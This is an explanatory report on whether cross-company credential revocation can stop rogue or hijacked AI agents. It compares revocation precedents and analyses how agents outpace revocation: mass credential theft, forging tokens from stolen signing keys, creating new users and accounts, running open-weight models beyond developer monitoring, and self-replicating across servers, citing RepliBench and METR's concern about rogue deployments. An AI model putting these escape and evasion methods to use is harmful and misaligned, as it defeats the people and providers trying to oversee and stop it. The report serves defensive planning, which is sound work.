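### Prior trust, shared names and a duty to act

All these schemes assume that the two companies have already made arrangements. Under OpenID Provider Commands, a service rejects a command from a sender it doesn't recognise as coming from an "unrecognized provider". Shared Signals needs a stream to be set up first, and Deochake's scheme and VERA need keys to be exchanged beforehand. A provider can arrange this with regular partners, but an agent that uses strangers' credentials may access a company its operator has never dealt with.

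The two companies also need a shared name for the agent. Email addresses work for employees, and Hardt and McGuinness let a service tell the identity provider which internal account number to use in later commands. Agents have no equivalent of an email address that every provider recognises, and South warns that vendors may each develop incompatible identity systems for them. A shared name would have done little to help Organization 1 in July 2026, because it saw only its own customer's login.

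By March 2026, the Shared Signals standard had been final for six months. It let one company send another a signed warning within seconds, but did not require the recipient to respond. Kolhe (2026), writing that month in *AI Security*, blames slow revocation between companies on "a missing protocol", which was no longer quite right.

Leaving that choice to the receiver helps protect honest customers. If every company automatically acted on every message, a single faulty or hacked sender could get those customers shut out of all of them. But deciding whether to act takes time, even within one company, as OpenAI's eight-day delay in June 2026 showed.

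## What have earlier cut-offs across many companies shown?

Companies had to cut off access across many organisations at once long before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Salesloft and CircleCI each lost credentials that other companies had issued to their customers. DigiCert had to quickly revoke tens of thousands of web certificates, although nobody had stolen them. Banks face a similar problem when a fraudster moves stolen money between them, and the FBI has a standing process for asking them to freeze it.

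### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift can connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. To make these connections, it held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other providers, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

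According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then into Drift's AWS systems, and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the intruder used the tokens from August 8 until at least August 18 to copy data from Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that the thefts may have affected more than 700 organisations.

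On August 20, the day Salesloft detected the problem, it worked with Salesforce to revoke every active access and refresh token that Drift held for Salesforce, whether or not the thief had used it. Customers then had to log in again to reconnect, which takes a few minutes.

Same-day revocation still came too late for many victims. Cloudflare (2025), which runs a large internet network, found that the thief logged in to its Salesforce account on August 12, studied it for several days, and copied the text of its customer support cases on August 17 in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the token on August 20, and Cloudflare heard about the theft on August 23.

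The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers had pasted into support requests. Only Cloudflare could cancel these, so it searched the text for them and had replaced them by August 29. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesloft also misjudged the extent of the theft, at first saying that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On August 28, Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on August 9 to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens itself, about eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, and Salesloft could only ask them to revoke each key at the service that issued it.

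Salesforce then disabled Drift's connection entirely at 04:09 UTC on August 28, and later that day disabled all of Salesloft's other apps too, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025). Salesloft said there was no evidence that its main product had been misused. Its customers could still call and email their contacts, but their records stopped updating between Salesloft and Salesforce, and their sales forecasts became unavailable. Salesforce let the other apps reconnect on September 7, but Salesloft had to help each customer reconcile ten days of diverging records before switching the connection back on.

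Salesloft took Drift offline from September 5 to September 16. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, dates the intrusion from March 22 to September 5, so revoking the Salesforce tokens on August 20 may not have ended it.

### CircleCI, January 2023

CircleCI automatically builds and tests software for other companies, which store credentials with it so it can reach their code and cloud accounts. On December 22, 2022, a thief who had infected an engineer's laptop copied customers' tokens and keys. CircleCI learned of the problem a week later, when a customer reported suspicious use of a GitHub token (CircleCI, 2023).

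The stolen credentials came from many issuers, and the response depended on who could cancel each type.

| Credential | Who acted | Started (UTC) | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub OAuth tokens | CircleCI, through GitHub's systems | December 31, 04:00 | January 7, 07:30 |
| CircleCI's own project tokens | CircleCI | Not stated | January 5, 03:26 |
| CircleCI's own personal tokens | CircleCI | Not stated | January 6, 05:00 |
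| Bitbucket OAuth tokens | Atlassian, which owns Bitbucket | January 6, 06:40 | January 6, 10:15 |
| AWS keys | AWS warned the owners, who had to replace the keys | January 7, 18:30 | Warnings complete by January 12, 00:00 |
| Other stored secrets | Each customer | January 5, 02:30, when CircleCI told them | Varied by customer |

Atlassian expired all the Bitbucket tokens in about three and a half hours, and users got new ones when they next logged in. Replacing the GitHub tokens took CircleCI a week. It used GitHub's API, which limits how many requests a client can send, and the work was slow even after the two companies arranged a higher limit.

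But the Bitbucket tokens stopped working only 21 hours before the last GitHub tokens did, because CircleCI did not start revoking them until January 6. By then the thief had held them for two weeks.

Customers had to handle everything else, and Zuber (2023), in *CircleCI security alert*, reminded them to replace each key at the service that issued it, not just delete it from CircleCI. The warning went out at 9:30 p.m. US Eastern time, and some customers complained about the timing. Zuber replied that companies should always disclose an incident as soon as possible.

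Replacing the keys took some customers weeks. The UK Ministry of Justice declared an incident the morning after CircleCI's warning and finished the repair on February 1 (*Incident on 2023-01-05*, 2023). Fewer than five customers had told CircleCI of break-ins at other services when it published its report. CircleCI could not check the true number because misuse would appear only in other companies' logs.

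### DigiCert, July 2024

DigiCert issues web certificates, the signed files that let a browser confirm it has reached the genuine site. Before issuing one, DigiCert has to check that the customer controls the site's domain name, which it can do by having the customer add a random string to the domain's public records. In some cases the string must start with an underscore so that it can't match a real web address. From 2019, part of DigiCert's system left the underscore out.

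DigiCert (2024) calls the odds of such a match "practically negligible". But the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, requires issuers to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of finding that its domain check was unreliable. Browser makers can stop trusting an issuer that breaks the rules, which would make its certificates nearly useless. DigiCert told customers it could not grant extensions. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* reports that the revocation covered 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers.

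Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's public report on the delay, gives the sequence:

- **July 29, 02:17 UTC:** DigiCert files its first report of the error.
- **July 29, 22:36:** It finishes listing the affected certificates and gives customers 24 hours.
- **July 30, 11:33:** It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop the revocation.
- **July 30, 19:01:** The court grants a temporary restraining order.
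- **July 30, 19:52:** DigiCert extends the deadline for all customers to August 3.
- **August 3, 19:30:** It finishes revoking the web certificates.

The customer was Alegeus, a healthcare financial technology company. Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* (2024) reports that Alegeus feared severe disruption and a loss of access for its clients. DigiCert's contract allowed it to revoke certificates without notice, but that did not prevent the order.

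DigiCert extended the deadline partly because of the court order and partly because several operators of critical infrastructure had said they could not replace their certificates in time without interrupting services. DigiCert consulted the browser makers, and Google's Chrome team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions, that the decision was DigiCert's, and that a delay would not by itself lead to sanctions. The rule allowed no exceptions, but in practice DigiCert delayed revocation once enough important customers objected.

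DigiCert then tried to limit the extra time to customers with exceptional circumstances, but it had no process for judging who qualified, because it had planned to refuse everyone. Large numbers of customers began claiming to qualify. On August 1 DigiCert gave up sorting the claims and gave everyone until August 3, except customers who said they had finished replacing their certificates. DigiCert finished revoking the certificates about 117 hours after notifying customers, nearly five times the limit.

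Most customers still replaced certificates by hand. Some thought DigiCert's email was a phishing attempt, and others never saw it. DigiCert had also taken 20 hours after its first report to notify customers, partly because the team with access to the certificate data was not readily available. It counted the 24 hours only from that notice, and said the rules were ambiguous about when to start counting.

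One critic argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline and left customers no time to go to court, but thousands of sites would have failed without warning because of an error that was very unlikely to harm anyone. Another critic suggested banning customers who sue to stop a revocation, but DigiCert doubted that it could restrict their right to use the courts.

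### Freezing fraudulent bank transfers

The FBI calls its process the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. A typical victim is a home buyer who receives an email that seems to come from a lawyer and wires the purchase money to a criminal's account. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how a freeze comes about:

1. The victim asks their own bank to recall the payment and provide a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if the recall turns out to be a mistake.
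2. The victim files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, including the details of the transfer.
3. If the case meets the FBI's criteria, its Recovery Asset Team sends those details to a known contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze.
4. The bank replies, and the team informs the local FBI office.

The bank decides whether to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to another bank and the FBI knows which one, the FBI asks that bank to freeze it too. For transfers abroad, the FBI works through the US Treasury's financial crime unit and foreign police.

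In 2025 the FBI started this process for 3,900 incidents, in which criminals had tried to take $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million, or 58 per cent, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The rate was 61 per cent for transfers within the United States and about 52 per cent for transfers abroad, the latter calculated from the same figures.

The rate covers only cases the FBI took on, which excludes most fraud. Fraud through hacked or faked business email alone cost victims $3.05 billion that year. The figures also don't show why 42 per cent of the money was not stopped, including how often a bank refused and how often the account was already empty.

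Individual cases suggest that a company's response depends on who asks. In August 2025, home buyers told their bank that they had wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster. Their lawyers tried to reach the receiving bank but could not. When the FBI asked, the receiving bank confirmed that it was holding the full amount.

A freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025 the FBI had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from an elderly home buyer in Missouri. The next month, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the bank queried the transfer, and the city's bank recalled it. The account's owner turned out to be a victim too. Scammers had told the owner to forward $1 million to Hong Kong.

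### The four cases compared

| | Salesloft Drift | CircleCI | DigiCert | FBI process, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Theft of an app's tokens | Theft of customers' stored credentials | A faulty check, with no known misuse | Reports from fraud victims |
| Number affected | More than 700 organisations, potentially | All customers with stored secrets | 83,267 certificates, 6,807 customers | 3,900 incidents |
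| Who decided | Salesloft and Salesforce together, then Salesforce and Google separately | CircleCI, Atlassian and each customer | An industry rule, then DigiCert and a court | The receiving bank, at the FBI's request |
| Time taken | Same day as detection for Salesforce tokens, 12 days after the first theft | 3.5 hours for Bitbucket, 7 days for GitHub, weeks for some customers | About 117 hours against a limit of 24 | The FBI reports money frozen, not time |
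| Collateral damage | Customers of an uninvolved product lost a connection for ten days | Emergency work for all customers | Rushed replacements and threatened outages | Some frozen accounts belong to other victims |

### What carries over to AI agents

An issuer that can cancel a whole class of credentials at once can act within hours. Every token Salesforce and Atlassian needed to cancel belonged to one app, so they did not have to judge each customer's case. A provider could cut off a hijacked agent product the same way if the product connects as a registered app.

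That works only when the credentials share something the issuer can search for. Tokens stolen from unrelated people, like those OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, have no such shared feature, so the issuer would have to find them one by one or cancel every customer's tokens. The Drift case is also less similar than it looks, because although Drift was an AI agent, the thief took its tokens and used them directly, and the agent itself did nothing unusual.

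Cancellation was quick in both cases, but it still came three days after the thief copied Cloudflare's data and two weeks after the theft at CircleCI. An agent would probably get more out of such a delay than a human thief, because it can work around the clock and try each new credential as soon as it finds one.

DigiCert's experience suggests that a fixed deadline will meet resistance wherever a critical service depends on the credential. Like Alegeus, a hospital supplier whose key an agent has stolen would face an outage because of someone else's mistake. If the supplier went to court, the case could take longer than the attack.

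But DigiCert's customers were resisting a precaution against a nearly impossible event. The owner of a stolen key has a much stronger reason to accept an outage, since the agent may be using the key to copy the owner's data. A judge would also have to weigh continuing harm to other people. An emergency cut-off of an agent may also involve far fewer than 6,807 customers, which would make it easier to consider each request for more time.

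The case for reversible measures is plausible, but these precedents support it only indirectly. Banks freeze accounts at the FBI's request, and Salesforce disabled a whole family of apps without evidence that most of them were compromised. The banks and Salesforce could undo these steps later. DigiCert's rule allowed nothing milder than revocation, and that case ended in court. But the cases differ in so many other ways that it's unclear how much reversibility affected the outcomes. Even a reversible measure can create extra work, as Salesforce's customers needed help repairing their records after the block.

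Money is easier to freeze than access. A stolen dollar is in one account at a time, and if the bank freezes it, the thief can't spend it and the victim may get it back. Suspending a credential disables every copy of it, but cannot recover data the agent has already taken or cancel other credentials it found in that data. The closest banking parallel may be the account takeovers the FBI now sees, in which a thief sends 50 or more payments at once to different accounts at several banks, and each bank can freeze only the money that reached it.

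## When does revocation fail to stop an agent?

Revocation stops an agent only if responders can cancel every credential it needs faster than it can replace them. An agent may outpace them by collecting credentials, creating its own, or opening new accounts, or it may run on a model and a machine that need no credential from any provider. Revoking every credential also can't undo what the agent has already done.

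Much of the evidence comes from agents run by criminals. These agents do what their operators want, so they are neither rogue nor hijacked. The operators won't help responders, and can supply new accounts and machines when the old ones stop working. A rogue agent has no operator helping it, but it could use many of the same methods.

### Collecting credentials faster than issuers cancel them

A simple model shows how an agent can keep its access while issuers cancel its credentials. Suppose the agent obtains new credentials at an average rate of *a* an hour, and each works for an average of *T* hours before it expires or someone cancels it. At any moment, the agent has about *aT* working credentials, roughly the number it obtained in the last *T* hours. If credentials arrive at random and independently, the chance that none works at a given moment is e^(−*aT*), and an unbroken period of access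 lasts (e^(*aT*) − 1)/*a* hours on average.

The table works this out for an agent that obtains two credentials an hour. The figures are invented.

| Average lifetime (*T*) | Average number usable (*aT*) | Chance that none is usable | Average spell of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 24 | About 4 in 100 billion | Effectively unlimited |
| 1 hour | 2 | 14 per cent | About 3 hours |
| 15 minutes | 0.5 | 61 per cent | 19 minutes |
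| 5 minutes | 0.17 | 85 per cent | 5 minutes |

If each credential lasts 12 hours, the agent always has a valid one. If each lasts 15 minutes, the agent has no access 61 per cent of the time, but each gap lasts half an hour on average before the next credential arrives. To stop the agent for good, responders have to cut off its supply of credentials, for example by closing the secret store it is reading.

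Overlooking even a few credentials can change the result greatly, because *T* is an average. If issuers cancel 95 per cent of the credentials after 15 minutes but miss the other 5 per cent for 30 days, the average lifetime is 36 hours and the agent has about 72 usable credentials. GitGuardian's retests of old leaks showed that overlooked keys are common.

Agents also tend to obtain credentials in batches, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face's stored secrets. For the same average number of credentials per hour, batches leave longer gaps between new ones, which gives responders a better chance of locking the agent out.

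The model also assumes that the supply of new credentials doesn't depend on the agent's access, but in July 2026 each set of stolen credentials led to others. Suppose each working credential leads to a new one every four hours. If credentials last 12 hours, each leads to three more and the agent's collection grows. If they last two hours, each leads to half a credential on average, and the agent eventually runs out. Fast revocation can therefore be more effective than the table suggests against an agent that has no other source of credentials.

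Real attackers can steal credentials much faster than two an hour. In September 2026, Google reported that a criminal had used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the criminal first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled the agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. CyberInsider explains that the credentials belonged to third parties, and that the attack was harder to recognise because the traffic came from the victim's legitimate addresses.

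Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be more than 300 an hour. At that rate, issuers would have to cancel each one within about five seconds to keep the average number of usable credentials down to 0.5. But this was a single burst, and some of the credentials may have been duplicates or useless to the agents.

Google also found an exposed server running a separate tool that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. An attacker with such a tool can discard the credentials that issuers have cancelled and concentrate on those the issuers missed.

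As of the second quarter of 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, Google had not yet seen attackers run a whole operation autonomously, from discovering a new flaw to exploiting it. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous groups of agents.

### Making credentials

An agent that steals a signing key, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, can make any number of valid tokens and set each token's account, permissions and expiry time.

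An agent that has an issuer's signing key can forge tokens that the issuer has no record of. Short token lifetimes don't help, since the agent can always make another. Even after the issuer withdraws the key, forged tokens keep working at any service that still accepts its stored copy of the matching public key. A service that updates its copy only once a day may accept newly forged tokens for up to a day after the withdrawal, even if the issuer's own tokens last only an hour.

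When an issuer routinely replaces a signing key, it can let services accept both the old and the new key until honest customers' tokens have expired. In an emergency, that overlap gives the thief more time. The issuer must either log out every customer whose token the old key signed or leave the thief with access, and it may well hesitate. Using separate signing keys for separate groups of customers would reduce the disruption, because the issuer could withdraw one key without logging everyone out.

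Services can also look up every token in the issuer's records and refuse any the issuer didn't create, but they then depend on the issuer at every request. Replacing the key doesn't remove accounts or API keys that the agent created with a forged token, so responders have to find those separately.

An agent with administrator access doesn't need a signing key to get new credentials, because the provider's own systems will create them. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, describes a case investigated by Sygnia, a security company. A lone attacker obtained one AWS access key through a weakness in a public application. The attacker then used AI agents or AI-assisted tools to search for more secrets while creating new users and access keys. Revoking the first key would have left those new keys working.

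An attacker can turn one key into many within minutes. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, observed an attacker go from first access to administrator rights in an AWS account in under ten minutes on November 28, 2025. The attacker moved through 19 identities, and several signs suggested that the attacker used language models throughout. Responders could at least find credentials created this way in the provider's records, unlike forged tokens.

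### Opening new accounts

Suspending an account stops its owner only if the owner can't easily open another. In a post-mortem published on December 2, 2026, the AI search company Perplexity described a two-week attempt by an AI agent to steal cloud credentials from its systems. The attacker could easily open new accounts, and wanted to use two leading AI models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers.

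The agent ran on Cairn, an open-source tool for testing computer security. Its operator sets a goal, and Cairn records what the agents learn and assigns them tasks. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that in one campaign, a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at a time.

*Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that switched to other accounts and addresses when Perplexity limited or blocked its traffic. The agent opened its first disposable accounts between October 24 and 28, and on November 2 it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. By November 4 it had used more than 40 email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses. The probing stopped by November 8.

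Perplexity says its controls blocked every attempt. The controls checked what each request was trying to reach and whether the account had permission, so the agent gained nothing by sending the same request from a new account. Blocking accounts and addresses alone would probably have delayed the agent only briefly.

Providers can make new accounts harder to obtain by checking customers' identities. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of whether models could copy and sustain themselves, found that models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled with these "know your customer" checks. Newer models may do better, and an agent that takes over an existing customer's account doesn't face the checks.

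### Running a model without its developer

A developer can't refuse an agent's requests if the agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer issued no credential for the model and can't recall copies already downloaded.

Attackers have begun to run open-weight models on stolen machines. Google suspects that a group linked to China did so inside cloud systems it had broken into. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) notes that this kept the group's activity away from commercial model providers' monitoring. In April 2026, another attacker used an exposed GitHub token to rent machines at a victim's expense. These machines had graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that AI models usually run on.

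A cloud host could shut down the machines a self-hosted agent runs on, but it would first have to learn that something was wrong, and a paying customer's machine running a language model looks normal. If the agent's operator owns the machine, the operator has no reason to shut it down. A self-hosted agent still needs credentials to enter most other services, so revocation can limit what it does there without stopping it from running.

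A drawback of relying on an open-weight model is that the best ones lag behind the best closed models. In July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. One of the two models was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used in its investigation.

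### Can a model obtain computing power and keep itself running?

Researchers have tested parts of this ability, and models have improved quickly.

| Evaluation | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *RepliBench*, 2025 | 86 tasks in 20 groups: obtain resources, copy model weights, install copies on other machines and keep them running | The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, with ten attempts at each task |
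| AISI, December 2025 | 11 of the 20 *RepliBench* groups | Best model in early 2023: under 5 per cent. Two models by summer 2025: over 60 per cent |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Break into a prepared server and install a working copy of a model | Claude Opus 4.6: 81 per cent. GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B: 33 per cent |

The *RepliBench* tasks included passing identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI reports that models did consistently well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access. In December 2025, AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in replicating themselves under real conditions. A model that passes the tasks separately may still be unable to complete all of them in sequence.

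*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could find a flaw in a web application, extract a login, enter the server and install a model that answered requests. Claude and GPT agents can't copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model. A closed-model agent could therefore leave behind an agent that didn't depend on the closed model's developer.

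The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only about 15 per cent of all its runs. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 16 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, while Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded in 81 per cent.

The copies could also make further copies. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. Without more human help, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test.

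Such chains may often fail. In a separate test, a larger Qwen model succeeded 19 per cent of the time at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all three in a row, though an agent that can retry each step would do better.

The test was easier than a real attack. Each server had one simple flaw, no defences and a login stored where the agent could reach it. The researchers told the agent which server to attack and gave the servers suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the internet is probably the main obstacle for current open-weight models. Renting a suitable server is cheap. The smaller Qwen models ran on a machine costing $1 to $2 an hour, or about $730 to $1,460 a month. An agent with some money, or access to someone else's cloud account, might not need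 to break into a server.

These evaluations measure what models can do when instructed, not what they would choose to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR thought it plausible that these agents could launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work on their own and no person knows about it, and that they might have a motive for doing so (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A rogue deployment on a developer's own machines would be easier to end than a self-hosted one, because the developer could shut the machines down once it noticed.

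### Acting before anyone revokes anything

Some harm is complete before anyone could reasonably respond. In the Sygnia case, an attack that would once have taken weeks took 72 hours. The attacker copied databases, blocked the victim's access to its stored files, reduced services to zero capacity and deleted queued messages. Muncaster reports that the attacker did this to show the victim what they could do in an extortion attempt. Revocation could not have recovered the copied data or removed the threat to publish it.

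Credentials in stolen data are an exception, because their issuers can still cancel them before anyone uses them. Acting quickly after a theft therefore still helps, as long as someone knows what the thief took.

### Does revocation still buy time?

Revocation may be worthwhile even when it can't stop an agent, because the agent has to spend time and money replacing what it loses. In the illustrative model, 15-minute lifetimes leave the agent with access for an average of 19 minutes at a time, with half-hour gaps in between. Installing a model on a new server took 30 to 60 minutes in tests by Air and colleagues, so an agent that needed continuous access for that long would often fail or have to restart.

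The Perplexity case gives this argument some support. The attacker spent two weeks looking for access to two particular models, which suggests that this access is valuable and hard to replace. Perplexity found records on the attacker's server indicating that the agent had also broken into two other companies, but neither break-in provided the model access the attacker was looking for. A stolen credential for a leading model would probably be worth cancelling even if the attacker could eventually find another.

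According to the attacker's records, the agent also found a customer's access token in an old version of some code at one of the two companies. Someone had deleted the token from the current version but had not revoked it, so it still worked, and the agent used it to take administrator control of the customer's workspace. Perplexity cautions that the records may exaggerate what the agent achieved.

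Even with a credential cancelled, the agent might have found another way in. In its records, Perplexity counted 37 occasions when the agent had marked a line of attack as a dead end, and in later tasks the agent used 19 of them as starting points for something new. A person might have given up after so many failures, but cancelling a credential may delay an agent like this only for as long as it takes to plan and try the next task.

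In the Google case, even a same-day response would have been too late to stop the agents from collecting the credentials. It could still have made many of them useless before anyone exploited them, but only if the issuers learned which ones the agents had taken. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to favour "attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

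In the attack that Sysdig observed, revoking the first credential would have achieved little after ten minutes. AWS's automatic response to keys leaked on code platforms would have been fast enough, but this attacker found the credentials in publicly accessible storage, which the code platforms' scanners don't search. Defenders had more time to respond to the Sygnia attack. A response on the first day might have prevented some of the later damage if it had covered the new users and keys as well as the original key.

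Revocation gains defenders almost no time against copies of a model that are already running on other machines. It might slow their spread, because each copy in the experiment needed a login to enter the next server. But the three-step chain took less than three hours, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

How long revocation delays an agent depends mainly on what the agent has to replace. The agent that attacked Perplexity went through dozens of email accounts in days, but after two weeks it had not gained access to either of the two leading models it sought. An agent that loses such access can switch to an open-weight model. AISI estimated in July that these models were four to seven months behind leading models in cyber skills.

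## Who can warn other providers, and who can order them to act?

Any provider may warn another that an agent is misbehaving, and an issuer that receives the warning may cancel the credentials it created. By December 2026 several organisations were helping companies exchange warnings, but none could cancel a credential or make an issuer cancel one. Governments could give orders in some cases, mainly to companies that develop or sell AI models.

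### Organisations that pass on warnings

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to manipulate a model, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the purposes for which members may use this information. One is incident response, which here means only preparing procedures and countermeasures in advance. Another is threat detection, which would let a member search its own systems for signs of an agent that another member had described. Neither obliges the member to cancel anything it finds.

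The Frontier Model Forum's members have so far shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. This helps them improve their models, but stopping an agent that is already running is a different task.

The Forum's members are also a poor match for the companies whose credentials an agent might hold. Amazon owns AWS and Microsoft owns GitHub, so a warning to either member could reach a large credential issuer if staff passed it on internally. Hugging Face, Slack and Tailscale are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so online services would probably have to wait.

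Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which companies tell one another about attacks. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan split the job between the White House's cyber director, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the Department of Homeland Security. Seven months later an official described the work as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, had argued against starting from scratch in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a private body in Florida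 that has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025. The name could confuse anyone looking for the federal centre in a hurry.

After the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three incidents became public, a group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, on August 4, 2026. Companies would report incidents and near misses to it in confidence, and any organisation affected would receive "timely notification". Its backers want shared learning, not blame or enforcement, according to Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. SAFE could therefore warn an issuer that an agent had its tokens, but the issuer could ignore the warning. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs supports the idea because the usual channels for reporting software flaws don't suit agents. When a model uses access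 it should never have reached, Krell said, "there's no patch to issue". The closest equivalent for stolen access is revocation, so SAFE's lack of power to order it is a real limitation.

The US government's main channel is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The JCDC also works with non-member companies, independent researchers and other countries' cybersecurity centres, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*. Under CISA's January 2025 playbook for AI incidents (CISA, 2025), a company can send a report through an encrypted web form and alert its contact by email. CISA then triages and analyses the report, and may add to it, publish it or discuss it further.

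Everything in the playbook is voluntary, and its scope statement excludes "AI safety topics", such as risks to human life, health or property. The playbook probably covers a case like Hugging Face, because a break-in by a rogue agent is still a cybersecurity incident. But it wouldn't cover an agent that was endangering people without breaking into anything.

China has a more detailed written plan. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe guidelines from September 2025 that sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four severity levels, and give steps for each phase of an emergency. They still consider the country's preparations for catastrophic AI incidents underdeveloped, because the existing rules mostly concern content and ordinary security.

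All these channels are slower by design than the secret-scanning partnerships, in which GitHub sends a report to a server at the issuer that can cancel the key. When someone reports to the Forum, an ISAC or CISA, people have to read the report and decide whom else to tell.

### How ready are companies and governments?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran two tabletop exercises in April and June 2025. Participants talked through an imagined emergency, an urgent loss of control at a leading AI company, and decided what they would do. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

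The exercises also revealed that developers and researchers were discussing the details of loss of control while policymakers had little idea what the term meant, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. An official with the power to act might spend the first hours of an emergency having the term explained. The institute ran the exercises to test something its working group already believed, and two discussions are thin evidence for a general claim. The scenario also took place at a single company, so it could not show much about whether a warning would reach an outside issuer.

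A study from the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), similarly found that governments and companies had no common framework for recognising a loss of control. Developers' safety policies were inconsistent about escalation, and nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The study recommends a shared definition, written escalation procedures and regular drills. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting.

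OpenAI's responders had no such threshold in June 2026, when they let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule applies only to its own staff, and companies still have not agreed on when one should warn another.

IST rated the summer's incidents at level 2 on its scale from 0 to 5, which means isolated cases outside the laboratory. It noted that each organisation had disclosed a different amount of detail, and asked what a standard disclosure form should contain.

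### What the law lets companies share

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes several legal obstacles to warning another company. Its main provisions, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, let a company share a "cyber threat indicator" with any other company, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. An indicator is roughly a technical detail that helps identify an attack.

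Privacy is one obstacle. Before sharing a warning, the company must remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, unless it is directly related to the threat. If an agent is using somebody's account, the account name is probably closely enough related to keep, but most of the owner's private files and messages would not be.

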